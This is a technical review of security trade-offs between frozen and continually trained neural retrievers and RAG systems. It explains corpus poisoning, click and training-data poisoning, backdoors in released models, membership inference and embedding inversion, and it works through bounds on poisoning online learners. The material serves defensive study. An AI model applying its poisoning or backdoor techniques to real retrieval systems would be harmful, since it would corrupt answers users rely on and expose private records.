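# Frozen and continually updated models in security-sensitive retrieval: poisoning, leakage and freshness

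## The parts of a retrieval system and what can be frozen

A retrieval system finds documents or stored records relevant to a question and passes them to a person or a language model. Web search engines and company intranets do this for people. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the documents and writes an answer from them. Many systems of both kinds now rank documents with a trained neural network. After release, the operator must choose whether to freeze the network, so that its weights (the numbers set by training) never change again, or let it keep learning from new documents, users' clicks and corrections.

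Whether parts of a retrieval system are frozen or updated affects its security. An attacker can poison the system by inserting material into the data it learns from or searches, which can change its results. A system that holds private records can also leak some of them. Freezing prevents some forms of poisoning and leakage, but it leaves the model with the vocabulary and associations it had when training stopped, while documents and questions keep changing. How much protection freezing provides depends on which parts of the system are frozen.

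### One query from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, a company's security team runs a search tool over two kinds of documents. The first is public vulnerability advisories, in which vendors and databases describe newly found software flaws. The second is the team's confidential notes on which machines run which products. New advisories arrive every day, and the tool logs what analysts click.

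The invented tool's pace resembles that of a real source, the National Vulnerability Database, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs as a public catalogue of CVEs, the numbered entries for known flaws. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly one-third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Its staff added details such as severity scores and product lists to nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 they have given priority to entries that meet set criteria and listed the rest without further analysis. Outside bodies called CVE Numbering Authorities submit entries, and an entry can change after NIST has analysed it. A search tool that uses this database therefore takes in text that its operator did not write and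 that NIST may never have examined in detail.

An analyst types "Halden gateway login bypass, are we exposed?" (Halden is invented too). The encoder, a neural network, turns the question into a vector, a list of typically 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which a query encoder for short questions and a document encoder for longer texts place their vectors in the same space.

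The document encoder does its work in advance. It has already turned every advisory in the corpus, the body of searchable documents, into a vector, and these stored vectors make up the index. At query time only the question passes through a network. A nearest-neighbour search then picks the k documents whose vectors score highest against it. With q for the query, D for the corpus and E for the encoder, the result is

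R(q, D) = the k documents d in D with the highest sim(E(q), E(d)),

where sim is a similarity score such as the dot product of the two vectors. The retriever R is the encoder and the search together. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that takes question and document together and reorders the best 50 to 1,000 candidates.

In a RAG system, the generator, a large language model, receives the question with the retrieved documents and produces the response y = G(q, R(q, D)). The analyst learns that Halden versions before 4.2 have the flaw and that two of the company's machines run 4.1. She skips the first advisory on the list, opens the second and corrects a wrong date in the response. The tool records all of this in a feedback log.

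The log has no effect on the search until someone trains on it. Yang, Tonellotto and colleagues (2025), in *MURR*, a study of search over streams of documents, expect working search engines to draw their training signal from implicit feedback of this sort. Their training item is a triple: a query q, a relevant document d⁺ and a non-relevant one d⁻. A click can supply the relevant document and a skipped result the other. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss

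loss = −log [ exp f(q, d⁺) / ( exp f(q, d⁺) + exp f(q, d⁻) ) ],

where f is the similarity score. If the encoder already scores the relevant document 3 points above the other, the loss is about 0.05 and the weights barely move. Swap the labels, as a dishonest click would, and the same scores give a loss of about 3.05, so that training pulls the weights towards the reversed order. One false click among thousands of honest ones should change little. How many an attacker needs is a question for experiments.

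Each version of an encoder has its own vector space, so a new version's query vectors may not match the document vectors that an old version produced. Yang and colleagues explain that operators therefore either keep one model for the life of the index, which limits how well it can search, or re-encode the whole collection after each update, which takes a lot of computation. *Query Drift Compensation (2025)* also describes re-encoding as straightforward but computationally demanding. Avoiding this work is a reason to freeze the encoder, apart from any security concerns.

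### Five designs

The advisory tool could run in any of five ways, which differ in what changes after release and when.

| Design | Encoder weights | Corpus and index | Feedback and stored records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fixed | Never change | One dated copy, never updated | No influence on results |
| Frozen model with live index | Never change | New and revised advisories enter daily | No influence on results |
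| Periodic retraining | A new version at intervals, say each quarter | Daily additions; a rebuilt index with each new encoder | Material for the next training run |
| Continual training | Small changes every day or every batch | Daily additions; old vectors need re-encoding or a compatible encoder | Material for the next small update |
| Frozen model with self-updating store | Never change | Fixed or live | The system writes records for itself and retrieves them later |

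If every part is frozen, the team searches a corpus snapshot, which is a dated copy of the advisories, and the same question will return the same documents next year. This suits an audit or a machine with no network connection, but the snapshot won't cover flaws that vendors disclose after its date.

A live index solves that problem without training, because the frozen encoder can turn a new advisory into a vector for the index. Yang and colleagues use this approach as their baseline and say that most earlier studies and applications work this way. *Hierarchical corpus encoder (2025)* describes a retriever that also accepts new documents this way, but warns that retraining and re-indexing may become necessary once additions distort the make-up of the corpus. Its experiment trains on 90% of a collection and then adds between 10 and 10,000 documents from a held-out 9%.

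Periodic retraining replaces the model on a schedule, which gives the operator time between versions to run an update gate, meaning a check, delay or approval that new data or a new model must pass before use. Continual training shortens that time. In each session, *CREAM (2026)*, a method for document streams, retrieves documents for the incoming queries, groups new queries and documents into clusters, selects training documents from those clusters and updates the encoder. The method needs no human labels, so a stranger who publishes documents into the stream may influence the weights without clicking on anything.

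Several methods freeze one part and train another. MURR leaves every old index unchanged and trains each new encoder to reproduce the old document vectors on a retained sample of 200 triples per session, so that new queries can still search old indexes. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space (2026)* includes a setting in which the document encoder and all its vectors stay fixed while a separate query encoder learns from a reward based on retrieval quality, the quality of the final answer, or both. Such a system belongs with the retrained designs, because an attacker who can influence the reward can affect what the query encoder learns. An operator might still call it frozen, since the index never changes.

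Simpler components can also change when no neural model is being trained. BM25, a ranking formula that predates neural search, has no neural weights, but its term statistics shift as documents arrive. If a team freezes its encoder but ranks often-clicked advisories higher, the system still has a component that learns from clicks.

The word "frozen" is most easily misleading when a system has a self-updating store. Suppose the analyst tells the tool that Halden 4.1 is safe if a certain setting is off. The tool saves this as a note and retrieves it the next time anyone asks about Halden. This changes its answers for every user who shares the store, even though the model's weights stay the same.

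### Who can write to the corpus

Freezing a model fixes its weights but does not limit who can add or edit the documents that the system searches. *DenialRAG (2026)* lists the usual routes for attackers: Wikipedia edits, web pages and search-engine manipulation in public systems, and company wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports in private ones. These routes require no access to the weights, the system's instructions or the servers.

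*TriShieldRAG (2026)* points out that a retrieval library such as FAISS, a widely used tool for nearest-neighbour search, does not track who owns a document or who may write one. The surrounding system has to enforce ownership and write permissions, and an attacker with a legitimate account already has access to that system. The fixed snapshot has a similar weakness, because a document planted before the copy date stays in the collection for as long as the team uses that snapshot.

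Whether an attacker can write to a corpus depends on the deployment, but many experiments assume it. *ToxicRAG (2026)*, for instance, assumes the attacker can add one document per target question and does not address whether any particular system would allow it. In the advisory tool, anyone who can get an entry into a public database can probably get text into the index, but only staff should be able to write to the internal notes.

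### Attackers who want to change the results

An attacker who can publish documents has what NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls resource control: power over documents or web pages that the system takes in while it runs. The attack is corpus poisoning. If P is the set of planted documents, the searchable collection becomes D′ = D ∪ P, and Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, count the attack as successful on a target query q when

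R(q, D′) ∩ P ≠ ∅,

that is, when at least one planted document is among the results. This is a low bar. The generator may disregard the planted text and answer correctly. ToxicRAG sets a higher one, under which the system has to adopt the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Both rates could go by the name "attack success rate", the share of targeted trials in which the attacker's result appears, so a figure means little until one knows which result the experimenters counted.

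The number of planted documents also matters. Suppose the tool passes five documents to the generator, and the planted ones match the query and outrank the genuine advisories. Three planted documents then make up a majority of what the generator receives, and five leave no room for a genuine advisory. TriShieldRAG identifies a planted majority as the case in which some of its later layers of defence can fail.

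Attackers also differ in what they know. In a black-box attack they have no inside knowledge of the models, while in a white-box attack they know the encoder and can calculate which changes of wording raise a document's rank. If the encoder is frozen and anyone can download it, white-box attackers can test documents against their own copy for as long as they like, because the encoder doesn't change. Changing it every week would at least force them to test their documents again. This is an argument for updating the weights to some extent, but experiments are needed to find out how strong it is.

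Attackers can also poison the system through clicks and corrections if the operator trains on them. Dataset Security for Machine Learning (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020), an early survey, distinguishes passive attackers, who leave corrupted data on the web for someone to collect, from active attackers, who send samples straight to the system that gathers them. False clicks are an active attack in this sense. The closest precedent in the survey comes from recommendation systems, where fake users submit ratings to promote a chosen product. Submitting a false click requires an analyst's account on the advisory tool, but only a browser on a public search engine.

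Contributors of training pairs have more direct control, since they write both the question and the document that counts as its right answer. The advisory team might download a public set of such pairs or buy one. Attackers can poison training through either clicks or contributed pairs. In both cases, the attacker chooses a set of examples P, and the operator trains on P together with the clean data C, producing weights θ′. The attacker wants a P that makes the resulting model return the desired wrong result on a chosen input. Because the attacker can't change θ′ directly, the attack is harder to aim than corpus poisoning, where the planted text itself appears in the results. Its effect can also last longer, because deleting the bad examples after training doesn't change θ′.

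The remaining attacker tampers with the model before release, by altering its weights or by offering a doctored model for others to build on. NIST classifies this under model control and supply-chain attacks. The attack typically creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or phrase triggers. Freezing the model does not protect against a backdoor and may preserve it. Retraining may not remove it either. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived after later users fine-tuned the model (trained it further for their own purposes).

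### Observers who want to learn what the system holds

Leakage is the disclosure of private data through outputs, stored vectors, weights or the differences between model versions. An observer who can only send queries sees only outputs, but these may be enough to reveal private data. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) write in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that leaving the weights untuned prevents leakage through the model's parameters but exposes the retrieved documents instead. The plainest case is verbatim leakage, which Arzanipour and colleagues define as a passage from the sensitive part of the corpus appearing in the response. They use a similarity threshold for near-copies.

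Attackers can have different levels of query access to a retrieval system. *DCMI (2025)*, which describes an attack on RAG databases, starts with an attacker who can see the probabilities behind the system's output and already holds a small part of the database, for example 1,000 samples. It then removes these advantages until the attacker can only submit a query about the document of interest. Results for the strongest attacker are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could learn through a chat window.

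Someone who holds the stored vectors, such as the company that hosts the index or a thief with a backup, can try to reconstruct the original text from them. This is called an embedding inversion attack, and it uses either the exact encoder or a substitute trained to imitate it. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) concludes that vectors need the same protection as the documents they came from. Freezing the encoder does not prevent this attack, and an inversion model that works on today's index should still work on the vectors the same encoder adds next year.

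The observer who can compare model versions matters most for the choice between freezing and updating. Suppose the advisory tool sends its encoder to analysts' laptops every month. Someone with the March and April weights can try to work out what the April training data contained by focusing on what differs between the two versions. Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers into four types by their access to the model and their prior knowledge of the data, but none of the four compares versions. Such comparison needs a separate category because it is possible only where weights change.

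The next table shows which routes are available to these attackers and observers in each of the five designs, but not how often attacks along those routes succeed.

| Attacker or observer | Everything fixed | Frozen model, live index | Periodic retraining | Continual training | Frozen model, self-updating store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes documents | Only before the copy date | Reaches the index on arrival | Index on arrival; weights at the next retraining, if documents serve as training data | Index on arrival; weights at the next update, on the same condition | Reaches a live index, and any record the system writes from the document |
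| Supplies clicks or corrections | No route | No route | At the next retraining | At the next update | If corrections become records |
| Contributes training pairs | Before release | Before release | Before release and at each retraining | Before release and at each update | Before release |
| Tampers with the model before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, and again with each new base model | Yes | Yes |
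| Can only query | The snapshot and the original training data | Current documents and the original training data | The same, plus feedback used in training | The same, plus the newest feedback | Documents, the original training data and records from earlier users |
| Holds stored vectors | The snapshot | The current corpus | The current corpus | The current corpus | Documents and stored records |
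| Compares model versions | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare | At each release | At each update, with little new data in between | No change in weights, though copies of the store differ |

With a frozen model and a live index, attackers cannot influence the model through clicks and can plant training pairs only before release, but they can still publish malicious documents. Continual training has an entry in every row of the table. A system with a self-updating store has frozen weights but still learns from the corrections people supply. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2026)* groups planted memory content with planted documents because both can persist from one session to the next.

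### Membership inference

The standard test of leakage is whether someone can determine that a particular document is in the system. This hardly matters for a published advisory, but if the document is a confidential draft about an unpatched flaw in Halden gateways, a competitor or an intruder can learn that the company has the draft and probably has the gateways.

In document-level membership inference the attacker has a candidate document x and tries to build a function A with

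A(x) = 1 if x ∈ D, and A(x) = 0 if x ∉ D,

using only the access that the threat model allows. This is the definition that Naseh and colleagues use. Their attacker can query the system and read its answers, has no read or write access to the corpus and does not know which encoder or generator is at work. The attacker does have another language model to write the questions, and a set of similar documents known to be outside the corpus. The method is to ask questions that are hard to answer without x. If the system keeps answering them correctly, x is probably there. The known outsiders show how well it does when the document is absent, which sets the threshold.

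Arzanipour and colleagues cast the same problem as a game. A referee flips a fair coin. On heads the referee draws x from the corpus, on tails from the documents outside it. The attacker submits a query, receives the response and guesses the coin. In their version the attacker learns which document x is only after sending the query, which makes the game easier on the defender than real life, where the attacker starts from x and writes the questions around it. A fairer game reveals x at the start. The attacker's advantage is then

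| Pr[A(x) = 1 given x ∈ D] − Pr[A(x) = 1 given x ∉ D] |,

which is 0 for someone who guesses blindly and 1 for someone who is always right.

Differential privacy can limit that advantage. It guarantees that adding or removing any one document changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A retriever can obtain this guarantee by adding suitable random noise to its similarity scores. The advantage from one response is then at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Arzanipour and colleagues give the limit as δ alone, which is correct only when ε is zero. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.105 plus δ, and at ε = 1 the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer constrains the advantage.

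Experimenters often report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate instead of average accuracy. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags 1% of outside documents as members, then report the share of genuine members it catches. This figure is more informative because an attacker who wants to act on a finding needs few false alarms.

Membership attacks can also target the training data. The attacker tries to find out whether an example was used to train a model M by looking for signs of memory, such as unusual confidence. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation (2026)*, a review, similarly separates attacks on the database from attacks on the generator. The same question applies to any encoder that learns from clicks. The distinction matters for deletion. If the team removes the confidential draft and its vector from a live index, the system can no longer retrieve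 it. But if an encoder trained on the draft last month, its weights retain whatever it learned from the draft until someone retrains it without that document. Freezing a model helps only with data that arrives after the freeze, because private data in the original training set stays in the weights.

### Harm, disclosure and staleness

A comparison of frozen and updated systems should separate three quantities. Harm under attack is what a poisoner achieves with a stated budget and access, usually measured as an attack success rate. Information disclosed is what an observer learns, measured as a membership advantage or as the amount of text recovered. Error from staleness is the accuracy users lose because the system is out of date, with no attacker present, and it takes a little more care to measure.

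Freshness is how well a system reflects the facts, documents and vocabulary current at the time of the query. For queries that users ask at time t, the staleness error of a system last updated at an earlier time s is

accuracy of the system updated to t − accuracy of the system left as it was at s,

with the same queries and the same scoring for both. The scoring can be as simple as the Success@5 measure in MURR, which gives 1 if a relevant document is among the first five results and 0 if none is.

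That error has two sources. The document may be missing from the index, as this morning's Halden advisory is missing from last month's snapshot. Or the document may be in the index, but the encoder fails to retrieve it because of drift, the change over time in the data and queries that a model receives. Yang and colleagues give the example of the query "Harris", which probably meant a different person in 2024 than in 2014. Shah and colleagues point to "corona" and "vaccine", whose usual contexts changed abruptly in 2020. A live index supplies the missing document but does not correct for drift. To measure the effect of drift alone, an experimenter has to test the old and new encoders on the same current corpus.

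Average accuracy is a poor way to compare the harm from staleness and poisoning because it ignores which answers are wrong. Suppose the advisory tool answers 100,000 queries a year. A stale encoder that lowers accuracy by one percentage point makes 1,000 answers wrong, scattered across whatever topics are new. An attacker who targets ten queries and succeeds on nine makes 0.009% of the answers wrong. By average accuracy, the stale encoder is more than a hundred times worse, but the attacker's nine wrong answers may all concern the one gateway they intend to break into.

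## What theory says about learning from a stream that attackers can write to

Whether updating helps depends on how fast hostile data can corrupt a model that keeps learning and how fast a frozen model goes out of date. Nobody can yet calculate either rate for a neural encoder, but a few lines of algebra give both for a running average, one of the simplest models that learns from a stream.

### A running average under attack

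Suppose the advisory tool keeps a point c, the running average of the vectors of incoming advisories, and treats anything far from c as suspicious. Each time the tool accepts an item x, it updates the average:

c ← c + α(x − c).

The step size α is the fraction of the way c moves toward a new item, so α = 0.01 moves c one hundredth of the way. A filter accepts only items within a distance r of c. Honest items scatter around a true centre, which moves a distance v per item as the subject matter changes. A share ν of all items is hostile.

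Attackers do the most damage with items at the very edge of the filter, on the side away from the direction in which the true centre is moving. Each of these pulls c back by αr. Let e be the gap between the true centre and c. An honest item lies, on average, at the true centre, so it closes the gap by αe. With each new item, the gap therefore changes on average by

v + ανr − α(1 − ν)e.

It stops growing when this expression is zero, which gives the worst steady error:

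e = (νr + v/α) / (1 − ν).

The term νr comes from the attacker. The term v/α is lag, the error in any average of past items when its target keeps moving. Dividing by 1 − ν makes both larger, because only honest items correct the average. A frozen c has neither term, but its error after t items is vt, which grows without limit.

With ν = 0.05, r = 1, v = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the updating model's error settles near 0.158, a level the frozen model's error passes after about 158 items. Without an attacker, the updating model's error would settle at 0.1, so lag contributes more to the error than the attack does. If both models start with no error, the updating model does slightly worse for the first 92 items, because drift and the attack both act on it before its corrections build up. If the true centre never moves (v = 0), the frozen model has no error, but the attacker keeps the updating model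 about 0.053 away from the centre.

Attackers need not spread their items evenly. A 5% share amounts to 20 hostile items in every 400. If all 20 arrive in a row, they move c by 20αr = 0.2, almost four times the 0.053 that a steady 5% share can sustain without drift. A smaller step size reduces this damage but increases the lag:

| Step size α | Lag term v/α | Steady error with 5% hostile items | Shift from a burst of 20 |
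|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.263 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.158 | 0.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.4 |

Halving α halves the burst damage and doubles the lag term, but leaves νr unchanged. Slower learning therefore defends against bursts but not against a patient attacker who controls a constant share of the stream. Burst damage also fades as honest items arrive, and at α = 0.01, 69 of them remove half of it. If the operator releases a version and freezes it right after the burst, that version keeps all of the damage.

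The model tracks only averages and ignores the scatter of honest items, which makes c jitter more as α grows. The steady-error column therefore overstates the advantage of large steps. The model also assumes that drift is constant and in a straight line, that the attacker always knows c, and that the filter accepts every honest item. The last assumption fails when drift is fast. At v = 0.01 the lag alone equals r, so the filter would reject many honest items and the average could stop tracking its target altogether. The formula also measures harm by distance alone, wherever the shift occurs.

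### Bounds for a detector that keeps learning

With no drift, the steady error becomes ν/(1 − ν) in units of r. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove this limit for a network-intrusion detector that works much like the running average above. The detector flags any request more than r from the centre of past traffic. The attacker wants it to accept a particular malicious request outside this boundary, and sends crafted traffic to drag the centre towards that request. The attacker knows the detector's exact state and can add data but can't change or delete any. They also prove that the best hostile item lies on the line from the centre to the malicious request, right at the boundary.

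How far the centre can move depends on what limits the attacker. In the table, i is the number of hostile items, n is the number of items in the detector's memory (so the step size is 1/n), and φ is the false-positive rate, the share of honest items that the detector rejects.

| Conditions | Limit on the shift, in units of r |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls all new data; detector remembers everything | ln(1 + i/n) |
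| Attacker controls all new data; detector has a fixed memory | i/n |
| Attacker supplies a share ν of new data | ν/(1 − ν), on average |
| Attacker supplies a share ν; operator caps the false-positive rate at φ | (ν + φ(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − φ)), on average |

The first two rows differ because a detector that remembers everything gives each new item less weight than the one before. Starting from 100 clean items, an attacker needs at least 172 hostile items to move the centre by r, and at least 1,909 to move it by 3r. Against a fixed memory of 100, the same shifts take 100 and 300. But legitimate changes lose weight too, so a detector that never forgets gradually becomes frozen. Kloft and Laskov raise this objection themselves, since they expect traffic to change. They also tried discarding the stored item most similar to each new one, hoping to keep the memory varied. In simulation, the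 attack still advanced at a constant rate per item, and that rate was higher in data with more dimensions.

If the attacker controls only a limited share ν of the traffic, the average shift of the centre is bounded however many items they send. At ν = 0.05, it never exceeds 0.053r. This bound assumes that the detector accepts all honest traffic, which becomes false as the centre moves and honest items start to fall outside the boundary. Each rejected honest item raises the attacker's share of the remaining traffic. To limit this effect, the operator restores a safe version and stops updating when the false positive rate exceeds a cap φ. With φ = 0.005, the limit on the shift rises only from 0.053r to 0.058r. However, the proof assumes that honest traffic doesn't drift. Real drift also pushes honest items over the boundary, so it could trigger the same cap and stop updates when they are most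 necessary.

The experiments used 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 classes of attack. When the attacker controlled all new data, a detector trained on 250 requests accepted each malicious request after the attacker had replaced at most 35% of its training set. For an attacker with limited traffic, Kloft and Laskov used the formula to calculate the share of traffic needed for each class, which ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated one attack for which the formula gave 15.2%, and it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. These shares are low because the malicious requests were already close to the boundary, at most 0.179r outside it. The theory can predict how far a given share of traffic will move the detector, but the operator still has to know how much movement is unsafe.

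### Attacks on classifiers that learn from a stream

A detector's centre moves directly towards each new item. In a classifier, how much an example changes the weights depends on what the classifier already predicts, so the attacker's task is less obvious. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) distinguishes two aims. In a semi-online attack, only the classifier at the end of the stream matters, while in a fully online attack, the attacker wants the classifier to make errors all along the stream. The semi-online attack resembles an attack on periodic retraining, where people use only the released version, and the fully online attack resembles one on continual training, where every intermediate version is put into use.

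Wang and Chaudhuri tested linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples, with an attacker who could see the whole stream and alter a limited number of examples. The best positions to alter depended on how the step size changed over time. If it stayed constant or fell slowly, semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream, where too few clean examples followed to undo the damage. If it fell quickly, attacks worked best and concentrated on the beginning, because the first few examples largely determined the final weights. A model that learns quickly and then all but freezes is therefore safe from late poisoning but unusually exposed to early poisoning. Kloft and Laskov's favourable result for a detector that never discards old items is consistent with this, because they assume the first n items are clean.

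An attacker who sees only past data is more realistic than one who can see the future, and may be nearly as effective. In *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019) studied an attacker who alters each item as it arrives, using past data to estimate what honest data look like. They proved an upper limit on how much this attacker loses by working from an estimate. For data drawn from a finite set, the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of items observed, so four times as many observations halve it. The proof assumes that honest data come from one unchanging distribution, so it doesn't cover drift, which would make old observations less useful to both the attacker and the learner.

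Filters make more difference. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) asked when four standard filters stop an attacker from steering a classifier to a chosen set of weights. Their semi-online attacker can insert up to K examples anywhere in the stream, while their fully online attacker knows only the past and can insert examples only at fixed positions. The learner is a linear classifier, logistic regression, updated after every example. An example labelled +1 pushes the weights in the direction of its vector, and one labelled −1 pushes them the opposite way. Whether a filter stops the attack depends on which directions it leaves open.

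The weakest filter limits only the length of the vectors. It allows vectors in any direction, so a simple attack always succeeds. The number of hostile examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision the attacker wants, so getting ten times closer to the target weights takes a fixed number of extra examples. A tighter length limit raises that number but also removes honest data.

Another defence lets attackers submit examples but has someone else label them, as in a search system where strangers publish documents and trusted staff judge their relevance. Its strength depends on which examples honest labelling still allows. If these include short examples that point from the current weights towards the attacker's target, poisoning is rapid. If they all lie in a convex region (one with no dents or holes) that contains no point in the attacker's direction, the attacker cannot reach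 the target with any number of examples.

The other two filters compare each example with the centre of its class, which the defender calculates from clean data that the attacker can't alter. One measures the ordinary distance to that centre, while the other, called Slab, measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres. Both allow rapid poisoning if the defender sets them so loosely that the permitted region contains the zero vector, because an attacker can then submit very short vectors pointing in any direction. Poisoning is impossible if the filter is tight and the permitted examples all push the model away from the attacker's target. In tests on four data sets, Slab could block the attacks even at settings that kept 70% to 80% of clean examples.

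Wang and colleagues also show that the same filter can be adequate for one task and useless for another. In their two examples, the attacker adds one hostile example for every ten clean ones, and the filter only limits the length of the input vector. In the easy task, inputs are either 1 or −1 and the label is the sign. Every clean example reveals the whole rule, so the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of clean examples. The hard task has 10,000 dimensions, and each clean example gives information about only one. The attacker can then cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples with probability above 0.99. Filters can also be too strict. A length limit below 1 would reject every clean example in both tasks and leave only hostile ones. When 10% of the stream was hostile in the experiments, error was mostly lowest with filters that kept 70% or 90% of clean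 examples.

### A guarantee against attackers who adapt

Most proofs of robustness before 2025 assumed that attackers prepare their data before training begins. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, allow the attacker to watch the model after each update and choose the next hostile item accordingly. Each incoming item is hostile with a fixed probability. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the attacker's average gain in the long run. For any function λ of the model's state θ, the gain can't exceed the largest possible value of

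expected λ(next θ) + gain(θ) − λ(θ),

where the search for the largest value covers all states and all hostile items that the filter permits. The function λ works like an account of future gains stored in the current state.

The running average shows how this works. Suppose the true centre stays at 0 and a fixed filter accepts only items within r of 0. Let the gain be the displacement θ, and choose λ(θ) = θ/α. The worst hostile item sits at r, so the next θ is on average (1 − α)θ + ανr. When we substitute this into the expression, the θ terms cancel, leaving νr. Therefore no attacker, however adaptive, can hold the average more than νr from the centre in the long run.

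With the earlier filter, which moved along with c, the limit was νr/(1 − ν). At a hostile share of 5%, the limits are nearly the same, 0.05r for the fixed filter and 0.053r for the moving one. At 50%, they are 0.5r and r. If the attacker supplies everything, the fixed filter still keeps the average within r, while the moving filter sets no limit. Freezing the filter while the model learns therefore gives real protection against a dominant attacker, but a fixed filter will in time reject honest items that have drifted out of its range.

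Bose and colleagues use such limits to choose an algorithm's settings, minimising ordinary error plus a weighted worst case under attack. The weight makes explicit how much accuracy the operator will give up for protection. They show how to compute the limits for running averages and linear classifiers, and leave other learning algorithms to later work. Like Zhang and colleagues, they assume the honest data follow a distribution that doesn't change.

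### Limiting attacks by time

All these guarantees depend on the hostile share, which an operator may not know. One person can open many accounts or publish thousands of pages. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, set no limit on the number of hostile items and limit the attack in time instead. Every item has a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. Attackers can choose when to act, but they can't backdate an item. Two quantities then describe an attack:

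earliness = end of data collection − date of the earliest poisoned item + 1,

duration = date of the latest poisoned item − date of the earliest + 1.

If an attack begins in August and is still running when collection ends in October, its earliness and duration are both three months. If it stops in August, its earliness is still three months, but its duration is one month. A model frozen in July is immune to any attack on its training data that begins in August or later.

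Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, gives an updating system some of this immunity. At the end of each period, the operator trains one new classifier on only the last n periods of data. The system outputs the majority vote of the latest k classifiers, and a fixed rule settles ties. The operator does not retrain older classifiers, so each period requires only one round of training. Training has to be deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same classifier.

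The guarantees come from counting the votes that an attack could have changed. An attack with earliness τ can affect only the latest τ classifiers. The answer is safe if it leads every other answer by at least τ votes among the older classifiers, or τ + 1 if the tie rule favours the other answer. An attack with duration τ could have happened at any time, but its data can reach at most τ + n − 1 consecutive classifiers, since each period's data go into n of them. The answer is safe if, for every possible position of that block, it leads every other answer by at least τ + n − 1 votes among the classifiers outside the block, or τ + n if the tie rule favours the other answer.

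Suppose the advisory tool uses nine monthly classifiers to label a new advisory "urgent" (U) or "routine" (R). From oldest to newest, they vote U U U R U U U U U, so "urgent" wins eight to one. If an attack began at most three months ago, the six older classifiers still vote five to one for "urgent", which wins five to four even if the attacker flips all three recent votes. If the attack began four months ago, the attacker could flip four votes and make "routine" win five to four. The certified earliness is therefore three months. For duration, the attacker can flip any three consecutive votes without changing the result. If each classifier uses one month of data, the label is therefore safe from any three-month attack. If each uses two months, a three-month attack could affect four classifiers, so the guarantee covers only attacks of up to two months.

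Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, predicting the category of each month's headlines from earlier months. They used a frozen pretrained language model, RoBERTa, to turn headlines into vectors, and trained a new small linear classifier on top of it each month. With n = 1 and k = 24, they could guarantee the answers for a sizeable share of headlines against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Average accuracy fell only slightly.

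A single classifier trained on only the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, against 53.15% when trained on the latest twelve months. The effect varied widely between subjects, because older data help when a subject is stable and hurt when it changes. Using the longer period lowered accuracy from 59.00% to 25.56% for world news but raised it from 52.30% to 62.26% for travel.

The vote also delays legitimate changes, because sudden news affects it in the same way as a sudden attack. If a product's name takes on a new meaning this month and all older classifiers learned only the old one, the new meaning wins the vote only after five of nine monthly classifiers have learned it. With 24 classifiers, 12 or 13 must have learned it, depending on the tie rule. An operator who wants protection against a year-long attack has to accept delays of about a year for changes of this kind.

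The duration guarantee assumes that poisoning ends when the attacker stops, but this can fail in a search engine that learns from clicks. Users can click only on what the system shows them, so if a poisoned model ranks a planted page highly, honest users may keep clicking on it after the attack ends, and those clicks prolong the poisoning. The earliness guarantee still holds, because it treats all data logged after the attack began as potentially poisoned.

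### How much applies to neural retrievers

The results for averages apply directly to the parts of a retrieval system that are averages, such as a click rate for each advisory or an anomaly filter over the vectors of a frozen encoder. An operator can put measured values of ν, r, v and α into the formulas and get a usable estimate.

They don't apply to the encoder's own weights. A neural network has no single centre, and a training example's distance from other examples doesn't limit its effect on the weights. One update can also change the vectors of many texts that the example never mentioned. Wang and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, along with backdoors and attacks on a single chosen input, which are the attacks a retrieval operator has most reason to fear. Zhang and colleagues' formulation of the attack works for any update rule, but nobody has shown how to compute Bose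 and colleagues' limits for a network of realistic size. The hard task with 10,000 dimensions suggests that search could be difficult to defend, since training on a click on a Halden advisory may do little to improve the encoder on other products. But neural encoders share weights across topics, so honest and poisoned examples can both affect results on other topics, and the comparison doesn't establish how hard search is to defend.

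More of temporal aggregation carries over to retrieval, because its proof relies on counting votes and holds for any deterministic learner, including a neural one. A retriever returns a ranked list instead of a label, but the operator could let each encoder vote on whether a document belongs in the top five. The main obstacle is storage, because each encoder needs its own index. An index of a million documents, with 768 numbers each at four bytes per number, takes up about 3 gigabytes, so 24 indexes would take up about 74 gigabytes. Retraining only a small component on top of a frozen encoder, as Wang and Feizi did, could avoid most of this storage, but the guarantee then wouldn't cover poison in the frozen encoder, because all the voters share it. The operator should date each text by when the system first collected it, because authors can put any publication date on a web page, and should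 reset that date whenever someone edits the entry.

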